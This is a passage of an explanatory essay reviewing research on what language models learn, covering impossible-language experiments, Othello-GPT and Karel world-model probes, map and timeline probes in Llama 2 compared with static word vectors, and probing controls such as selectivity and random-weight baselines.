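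This is true even of mathematical discoveries. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

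Neither proof can have been a frequent string in the training text, because nobody had found one before. Repeating common sequences therefore can't explain them. But each step of a new proof can resemble familiar ones, and a finished proof doesn't record how many attempts failed or what guided the search. The proof checker Lean confirmed that each step of the Hirsch proof follows from earlier ones. It would have accepted the same text from a mathematician, a language model or a program that tried steps at random, although the random program would almost certainly never have finished.

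## Models trained on data made for the purpose

To narrow down which rules could explain a model's correct answers, researchers train small networks from scratch on text they have altered or generated. They know which regularities the text contains, what situation underlies it, and what information the network never received. These networks and texts are much simpler than a chatbot and its training data, so the results show what training a network to predict text can produce but don't establish what it produced in any particular chatbot.

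### Languages no child could learn

Linguists call a language impossible if children could not acquire it the way they acquire English or Hebrew. They disagree about where the boundary lies, but many think no human grammar determines a word's position by counting words. Chomsky and his co-authors claim that models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training GPT-2 from scratch on a dozen altered versions of English.

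The counting languages replace the usual verb endings with a separate marker, S or P, that shows whether the subject is singular or plural. In the control language, the marker comes right after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf". In the impossible language, it comes four words later, as in "They clean his very messy bookshelf P". Another version counts four tokens instead of four words. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so the marker lands inside the word, as in "They clean his very messy books P helf".

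GPT-2 learned to predict the marker in the right place in all three languages. It did best when the marker followed the verb, and it was better at counting tokens than at counting words. People would presumably find the token rule harder, since they don't hear "bookshelf" as three pieces. GPT-2 therefore learns some rules better than others, but at least one of these differences comes from how software splits its text into tokens.

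Kallini and colleagues also looked for where the networks represent the subject's number. They took activations from a sentence with a plural subject and put them into the same sentence with a singular one. In all three languages, this changed the predicted marker when they replaced the activation at the subject in early layers, or the one just before the marker in later layers. The networks learned much the same solution for the natural and unnatural rules, but learned it sooner for the natural rule.

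For the other languages, the researchers compared perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Unaltered English had a lower perplexity than every shuffled version throughout training. Randomly shuffled sentences had the highest, followed by languages with one fixed shuffle for each sentence length, then those with shuffles inside short windows. Reversed sentences were much closer to their control, and the counting languages barely differed from theirs by this measure.

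Such a comparison is fair only if the languages are equally predictable in principle. Reversed English meets this condition. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities in either direction, so a perfect predictor would have the same total loss on both. The same is true of any alteration that a reader could undo, including the fixed shuffles. If GPT-2 does worse on such a language, the difference comes from GPT-2 and its training. Random shuffling, however, adds noise. A sentence of nine different tokens has 362,880 possible orders, so shuffling it can add up to 18.5 bits of unavoidable loss, or about two bits per token. High perplexity on randomly shuffled English is therefore weak evidence about which languages GPT-2 learns more easily.

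In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Greek and Hebrew, with six altered versions of each. If GPT-2 learned natural languages more easily, the natural version should have had the lower perplexity, averaged over training, in most of the 54 comparisons. It did in 28, about the number expected by chance (p = 0.892). Many of the learning curves nearly coincided. Russian and Italian were also harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages, so difficulty did not separate possible languages from impossible ones.

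The results varied with the type of change, however. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder, while reversing whole sentences made only two harder. Exchanging the first and third tokens also made only two harder, but it is a weak test of what is difficult for GPT-2 because it leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

Tokenisation may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Kallini and colleagues shuffled pieces of words, so the parts of "bookshelf" could end up scattered across the sentence. That makes prediction harder, because the end of a word is easy to predict only when its beginning comes just before it. Ziv and colleagues used whole words as tokens, so shuffling couldn't split them. They also used different training settings and acknowledge that these might matter, but they argue that a method for explaining human language shouldn't be so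 sensitive to them.

Results for reversed English also conflict. *Large language models are not about natural language*, a critical commentary from 2025, cites work by Luo and colleagues in which models did not distinguish normal from backward English. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 had a final loss of 0.83 for natural text and 1.81 for reversed text, but with only one training run for each.

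### Human-like limits and other limits

The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, used the 2024 results to argue that language models have learning biases that match human language. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) disagree in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They point out that any learner would struggle with the shuffled languages, because the random shuffle has no word order to learn and the fixed shuffles are in effect a separate arbitrary language for each sentence length. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which Bowers and Mitchell think is enough to rule out such models as accounts of how people learn.

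Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that all the altered languages in the 2024 study were harder to learn than English. They distinguish hard constraints, which exclude a language, from soft ones, which only make it less favoured. In their view, language models have soft constraints, such as a preference for information locality, where words that help predict each other stand close together. They also doubt that people meet the critics' standard. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Critics cite brain imaging from the same line of research, in which possible and impossible languages engaged different regions.

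In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using both models' successes and their failures as clues. Many models, for example, have nearly perfect memory over long stretches of text. If researchers weakened that memory and the model's preferences moved closer to human ones, limited memory might help explain why human languages keep related words together.

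Futrell and Mahowald argue more convincingly that a learner can be informative without sharing every human limit, but Ziv's results make it doubtful that GPT-2 shares many of them. This dispute is about whether a model resembles a human learner. The claim that nothing limits a model's rules is much stronger, and Bowers and Mitchell's own argument counts against it. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. Every learner therefore has preferences, though not necessarily human ones. The experiments also reveal little about meaning, because a reversed sentence has the same content as the original when read from right to left.

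Some preferences follow from a network's design and training settings. An induction head is a part of the attention mechanism that copies from earlier in the passage. If "visited Sydney" has appeared and "visited" appears again, the head raises the score for "Sydney" as the next word. This is a surface rule because it works the same way whatever the two words mean. Earlier researchers found that a network ordinarily needs at least two layers to form such heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that none formed when a network could see 16 tokens or fewer at a time. For the heads to form, repeated word pairs also had to be frequent and reliable enough in the training text.

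They fitted a formula for when the heads appear:

U ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where U is the number of weight updates, B is the number of passages in each update and C is the length of a passage in tokens. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. With passages of 256 tokens, it gives about 6,600. The number of parameters made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion. Researchers can therefore partly predict when this rule will form, but the limits on it depend on repetition and passage length, with no reference to meaning.

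### A game board behind a list of moves

To test whether prediction makes a network track a situation, researchers need a situation that they can check but the network cannot see. Board games provide one. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so players have to follow the captures to know which moves are legal.

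In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as "D3, E3". The network had eight layers and was trained on 20 million games, according to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). The training data included no images of the board or statement of the rules, but nearly all the moves the network predicted were legal.

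Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. With squares labelled black, white or empty, linear probes were 76% to 79% accurate and nonlinear probes 88% to 98%, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). A nonlinear probe is flexible enough that it might compute the board itself, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* raises. Nanda and colleagues reduced this worry by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, which allowed a linear probe to reach 99% accuracy. These labels suit the task because the same rule for legal moves applies to both players, whereas black and white labels would require a separate rule for each.

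A network could also get much of the board right without following captures, by tracking who placed each disc. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probe with a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe closes 92% of the gap between this simpler board's accuracy and perfect accuracy.

The most important evidence comes from edits to the network's internal board. Suppose the player has a disc on C4, the opponent has one on D4, and E4 is empty. E4 is a legal move because it traps the disc on D4. If an experimenter changes the activations so that D4 counts as the player's disc, E4 should become illegal, unless it traps discs in another direction. After edits like this, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even though the moves in its input had not changed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process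 in which the network updates its board, then uses the board to find legal moves.

The edits are strong evidence against a rule that goes directly from the list of moves to the next move. They show that the board, besides being decodable, helps produce the output. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that chess-playing models contain comparable representations. Other researchers have described the computations in an Othello model as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each cover some positions. A network could have both an internal board and a bag of heuristics if the narrow rules update the board.

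### Programs and the robot they control

Programs are closer to language and allow a similar test, because each command has an exact meaning. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a teaching language in which commands move a robot around a grid. A robot that starts facing north and runs the program "move, turn right, move" goes one square north, turns east and goes one square east.

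Each training text gave five starting grids and the grids that resulted, followed by a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The texts never showed the grids in between. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 such programs and tested it on new pairs of grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote were correct.

This ability came late, well after the model had learned what programs look like. During the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. Over the next quarter, they became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. Nearly all the remaining improvement in accuracy came in the last quarter, when variety hardly changed.

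Jin and Rinard used probes to read the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle, at each point as the model wrote a program. The combined accuracy was 63% for a linear probe and 82% for the most flexible one. In the second half of training, accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together (R² between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear fit).

The researchers tested whether the activations contained only a record of the commands, from which the probe worked out the robot's position. They changed what the commands meant and trained new probes to read the resulting positions from the same activations. If "move" and "turn right" swapped meanings, a plain record of commands should be about as useful as before. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the activations already reflected the real meanings. But the researchers did not edit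 the activations, so this control does not show that the model uses the robot's position to choose the next command, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT's board show that it uses the board to choose legal moves.

The probes were also used to predict where the robot would be after commands the model had not yet written. Two commands ahead, the most flexible probe was 77.3% accurate. Someone who knew the robot's current state perfectly and assumed nothing would change would score 75.6%, so this is only slight evidence that the model plans ahead.

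Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on Java code without any sample outputs. Jin and Rinard's model did get sample outputs, so it doesn't refute Bender and Koller's prediction. It does show that a network can infer something like the steps between inputs and outputs without being shown those steps or told how to interpret the examples.

### Street maps and orbits

An internal state that tracks a situation should not depend on how the text reached that situation. In Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into two tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

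A model that has learned nothing about the state of a game can still score well on a test that checks only whether its next token is legal. In a simplified version of Connect-4, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

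Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". One set of routes followed the shortest path, another followed shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and a third wandered at random. A perfect score in every column of the table would be 1:

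| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current location | Treats the same state alike | Tells different states apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional mistakes can't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one. The problem also showed up when the models had to take detours. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes dropped from 99% to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8% when they replaced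 10%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

The training data account for some of these failures. A driver on the shortest path never takes most of the legal turns, so a model that gives them almost no probability is predicting its text correctly, but this counts as a mistake about the map in the tests. Similarly, in Othello, a model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games did poorly, probably because good players avoid most legal moves. But the training data don't explain the failure of the random-walk model, which was trained on all kinds of turns and still treated only half of the identical states alike.

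A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model uses its picture of a situation in new tasks. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999), then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

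The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

For Othello, the researchers assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and fine-tuned networks on a small number of examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without that training. When they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still had the right legal moves. The networks seemed to recover only as much of the board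 as they needed to find those moves.

This result is compatible with a probe that reads the board with 99% accuracy, because the two tests measure different things. A probe shows that the board is somewhere in the activations. Fine-tuning on a few examples shows which features the network uses for a new task, and those could include the order of the moves or the set of legal replies. A network can therefore use a board to predict moves without applying it to anything else, which seriously limits the claim that it understands Othello.

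In a follow-up on orbits, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to design choices. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring positions started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from data that those positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. In simplified simulations, the researchers gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to its training inputs, which stopped small errors from building up. The network then predicted orbits well but still did not favour Newton's forces.

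What mattered next was how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law needs only two. For a planet at position r(t), with GM standing for the strength of the sun's pull, the next position after a short time Δt is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t) · Δt² / |r(t)|³.

When a network had only two positions available, a linear probe could read the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), but it read the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). When a network had 100 positions, the probe read the shape better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The second network seems to have fitted an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, and continued it. Liu and colleagues used only probes here, so they did not establish which quantity either network uses.

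They regard the ellipse method as curve-fitting that falls short of real understanding. But the ellipse correctly describes the orbit, and the network that used 100 positions made better long-range predictions. Neither network relied on how often certain positions occur together. The experiment is better evidence that a network's design can determine which of two correct descriptions it learns when both predict the data.

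### Words for things in a scene

In all these experiments, the network had to recover a situation that its text never described. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined how a network connects a word with a thing in a scene. The researchers used transcripts of speech with children, which include notes such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. To the network, the "book" in a note and the spoken "book" were therefore as different as "book" and "horse", so it had to learn the connection.

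To measure this connection, the researchers compared how well a network predicts a spoken word when the scene contains the matching object and when it contains another. For example, the note might be "asked for a new book" and the utterance "I love this". The gain for a word v is the average of

log [P(v | scene with v) / P(v | scene with another object)].

If the probability of "book" is 0.04 with a book in the scene and 0.01 with a toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. The researchers averaged this gain over 100 nouns, each with 10 contexts and 99 mismatched objects.

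The gain grew during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer design that compresses earlier text into a running state. It stayed small in LSTMs, an older design that also passes information along step by step. To test how well co-occurrence explained which nouns had large gains, the researchers counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both of a noun's tokens. In transformers and Mamba-2, the R² between the logarithm of this count and the gain rose sharply at first, then fell while the gain kept growing. In LSTMs, R² kept rising but the gain hardly did. The LSTMs seem to have learned the co-occurrences but been unable to use them to predict the right word.

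Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence explains the early gains in transformers but not the later ones. R² could also fall because the network has seen even the rarer pairs often enough that their counts no longer explain differences between words, even if it learned every pair from co-occurrence. The result rules out a simple proportional link between count and gain throughout training, but it doesn't show that the later learning came from something other than the pairs.

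The researchers also identified the components responsible in a 12-layer transformer. They looked for "aggregate heads", attention heads that carry information from the object in the scene to the position just before the spoken word. Late in training, each prompt had about seven on average, mostly around layers 7 and 8. Switching them off raised the average loss on the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave a loss of 4.76. Switching off other heads, which gather information at the object's position in earlier layers, had no such effect.

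These heads affect the output, and they connect two tokens that have no form in common. But a surface rule could produce the same effect if the network had learned which tokens form pairs and raised the score of a spoken word whenever its partner appeared in the scene. Ruling this out would require varying how the scene describes the object. After "asked for a book but got a ball", a network that follows the scene should favour "ball" in "I love this", while a rule that responds only to the presence of the tokens would give no basis for preferring it. The notes are also text, so the experiment connects symbols with other symbols, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

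They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs in place of notes. A transformer trained on conversations about images showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain. Switching off its aggregate heads late in training raised the loss from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The researchers found similar heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model that takes both images and text, but did not systematically test the effect of switching them off.

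## Reading meaning from activations with probes

Researchers can use the same kind of probe that recovered the board state from Othello-GPT to look for representations of places, dates and feelings in a full-scale language model. But the words in a passage of ordinary text often reveal its topic, so a probe may succeed by detecting those words, even if the model has inferred nothing about what they describe. Lists of Othello moves largely avoid this problem.

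### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations contain the latitude and longitude of places. The researcher collects thousands of place names with known coordinates, runs each name through the model, and saves the activation at the name's last token in one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists form the rows of a matrix A, and the coordinates form the rows of a matrix Y.

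The probe is a third matrix, W, which turns an activation into a predicted latitude and longitude. Ridge regression chooses it by the formula

Ŵ = argmin_W ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. The term ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error on the training places, and λ‖W‖² is a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with 4,096 weights per coordinate could fit accidents of the training places.

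An example with one number per activation shows what the penalty does. Three places lie 30 degrees south of the average latitude, on it, and 30 degrees north of it, and their activations are −1, 0 and 1. The formula gives a weight of 60 / (2 + λ). With λ = 0, the weight is 30, which fits all three places exactly. With λ = 1, the weight is 20, so the predictions stay closer to the average.

The researcher then scores the probe on places that it did not train on, using

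R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. For three cities at latitudes 20, 40 and 60 and predictions of 30, 40 and 50, the squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average to 800, so R² is 0.75. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. Worse predictions than that give a negative number.

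The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. Only the probe learns from the coordinates, and this is why its success needs careful interpretation.

### A map in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained such probes to predict the locations of 39,585 places around the world and the years of death of 37,539 historical figures. For places, R² was 0.88 in the smallest Llama 2 model and 0.91 in the largest, with 70 billion parameters. For years of death, it ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. Probes for locations within New York City did much worse, at 0.22 to 0.36, probably because most of the places were obscure.

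Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes hardly improved on linear ones, so the information was available in linear form. Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or coherent representations of the real world, and they concluded the latter. In their view, the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", though not yet a model of how the world changes.

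The researchers also recognised that a probe could produce a map that the model lacks. If the activations contained only a separate marker for each country, the probe could learn one latitude and longitude per marker and place every town at the centre of its country. The geometry would then come from the coordinates the researchers supplied. To test for this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe.

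For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the smallest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.17 when the probe had seen no other places in the same country during training. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They called this weak evidence for a real map, since markers for larger regions could also produce it.

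### The same places in static word vectors

Places near each other tend to appear with the same words, so static word embeddings also contain a rough map. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the Llama 2 result such embeddings can reproduce. The study used the same places, the same training and test split, and the same kind of probe, but gave the probe the average of the static vectors for the words in each name instead of an activation.

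Three published sets of word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) represent names without a network processing them. Probes on these vectors had an R² between 0.50 and 0.59 on places, compared with 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On years of death, R² was between 0.42 and 0.57 with the word vectors and 0.79 with Llama 2.

To find out what information the probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors resemble those of eastern or western place names. Eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western place names were closer to the names of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Many of these words correlate with longitude without specifying it.

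Llama 2 still does considerably better than the word vectors, and most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Position in this dataset varies mostly between countries, so predicting the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama 2's.

Within countries, the ordering of places is much weaker. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true latitudes and correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Results were similar for historical figures, where almost all the variation was between centuries. Within a century, the correlation was no higher than 0.12 for any representation.

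Only 4% of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so placing towns correctly inside their countries can add at most 0.04 to R². The overall R² is therefore a poor test of whether a model has a detailed map, and the correlations within countries are more informative. By that measure, Llama 2 is clearly better than GloVe but far from accurate.

Another of Barenholtz's analyses suggests that the activations contain more local detail than the figure of 0.35 implies. After Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's activations whatever a linear formula could predict from a place's country, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weights had presumably served mainly to separate countries, because that reduced its error most. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations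 fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Both kinds of representation therefore share some local order, but most of the order in the activations is not linearly predictable from the static vectors.

### When the vector belongs to the right place

An average of word vectors doesn't distinguish one Springfield from another, so Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. Training fits each article's vector to the words around links to it and to the articles linked with it. Towns that share a name therefore have separate vectors, and the probe doesn't have to disambiguate them.

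The table compares the representations on places for which such a vector exists, so the values differ slightly from those above:

| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Latitude order within countries (r) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 |
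| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 |

The static vectors for identified places match Pythia's R² and fall about 0.1 short of Llama 2's. On years of death, they reach an R² of 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from Llama 2's 0.82. The transformers have a larger advantage on places when measured by median error, which is 1,192 kilometres for Pythia and about twice that for the static vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can lower it sharply even if the rest are accurate.

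Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the static vectors, because they come with the place already identified, whereas a language model has to infer it from the name. The place names also came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz therefore presents the result as an existence proof that fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once someone has supplied the right place.

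None of the representations passed a harder test, in which a probe trained on four continents had to predict locations on the fifth. For Llama 2, R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. GloVe scored −0.52 and −0.89. However, a failure this general is little evidence about the model. A probe trained without the Americas has seen almost no places at those longitudes, and a linear formula may not extend correctly so far beyond its data. A model could therefore have a good map in its own coordinates and still fail. When Barenholtz instead left out whole periods of history, Llama 2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while every static representation stayed below zero, so the transformers seem to encode a little more of a timeline.

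Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding, even for new places, doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, but not that language models lack internal models of the world. Their advantage over the baseline could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison can't fully separate the two. The baseline also can't address evidence from changing a model's activations. The largest transformer in the study was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

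This result undermines Gurnee and Tegmark's inference from a readable map to something beyond statistics, because a purely statistical method yields much of the same map. But critics of language models need further argument to claim the result as support, because word associations, like those behind the circle of months, carry information about the world.

### Pain and emotion

The same baseline applies to claims about feelings. Tagliabue and colleagues reported that the activations of 25 open models distinguish sentences about pain from other sentences. One pain sentence reads "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and one control sentence describes approaching footsteps. They computed a "pain direction" by subtracting the average activation for controls from the average for pain sentences, after removing some of the variation among the controls.

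Barenholtz built the same direction from averaged word vectors. The AUC is the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. The word vectors reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, and the language models reached 0.91 to 1.00. The word vectors were much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71, while the language models were reported to separate the two in every case.

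Earlier researchers had asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about a character's emotion without naming it, then found directions for the emotions in the model's activations. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written under the same instructions. Using averaged word vectors, Barenholtz identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even without naming the emotion, the stories evidently contained many other words associated with it.

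The original researchers also used scenarios that changed a single quantity and kept the wording almost the same. Averaged word vectors can't reproduce that test, and Barenholtz considers it one of the better places to look for evidence about the model itself.

### Did the probe learn the task?

A probe can also score highly because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might simply identify each word from its activation and apply a memorised label.

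To measure this, they gave each word the same random label in every sentence. "Cat" might always count as a preposition and "run" as an adjective. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, got 97.2% of part-of-speech labels and 71.2% of random labels right. Its selectivity, the difference between these accuracies, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes labelled parts of speech almost equally well, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to 10 units, its selectivity rose to 16.6 points and its part-of-speech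 accuracy barely changed.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it made the word easier to identify.

Several researchers have criticised the method:

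- *Unnatural labels.* *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has one fixed label in the control task, which makes the control an unusually simple memory test.
- *Dependence on the model.* *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. A high control score therefore reflects the activations as well as the probe.
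- *Whole sentences.* Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that it is less clear how to build such a control for properties of a sentence, because the random labels belong to words.

Control tasks have a larger gap when used to test the claim about frequency and meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Even where that is right, a static word embedding can encode the property too. Selectivity guards against probes that memorise, but memorisation was never the main worry for Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, because they tested their probes on unseen places, where memorised coordinates don't help.

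### Networks with random weights

Another check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. The best-known precedent is a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, but they had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

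*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version of this check for language models. A researcher trains one probe on the real network and one on each of B copies with random weights. If k of the copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, of which three match the real network, this gives 4/101, or about 0.04.

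The paper applied the test to BERT, using probes to label 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on copies with random weights, although the later layers came closer. Probes on the random copies can succeed because random weights scramble a word's vector without erasing it. "Awful" still produces a recognisable pattern, and the probe can learn from its training labels that this pattern goes with negative sentences.

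For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers do better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since the network's input vectors already contain much of it.

The paper also repeated the test for world places on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, this time keeping the trained token vectors and randomising only the layers above them. A probe on the token vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the trained network had a clear lead, so its processing adds some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

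A fully random network is a weaker baseline for this claim than a static word embedding, because it contains no knowledge of any corpus. A model that has learned only which words occur together could easily beat it. The version with trained token vectors is a stronger baseline, because comparing a model with it measures what the layers add to the knowledge stored for each token separately.

### Relations between pairs of words

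Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested relations between words instead of topics. They put pairs of words from WordNet into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They then trained a linear probe to classify the words as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, or the second word as more general ("dog" and "animal") or more specific ("dog" and "beagle") than the first. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

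Antonyms such as "happy" and "sad" occur in much the same contexts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe recognised 98% of antonym pairs at the best layer but only 74% of synonym pairs. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia, the figures were 68% and 49%. The cosine similarity of the words' activations showed almost none of this. In the larger models' middle layers, it was nearly the same for every kind of pair. A distinction can therefore be easy for a probe to read and still have little effect on how similar two activations are overall.

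The antonym score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score from static vectors. Many antonym pairs in WordNet, such as "happy" and "unhappy", share a stem, which a probe could use as a clue.

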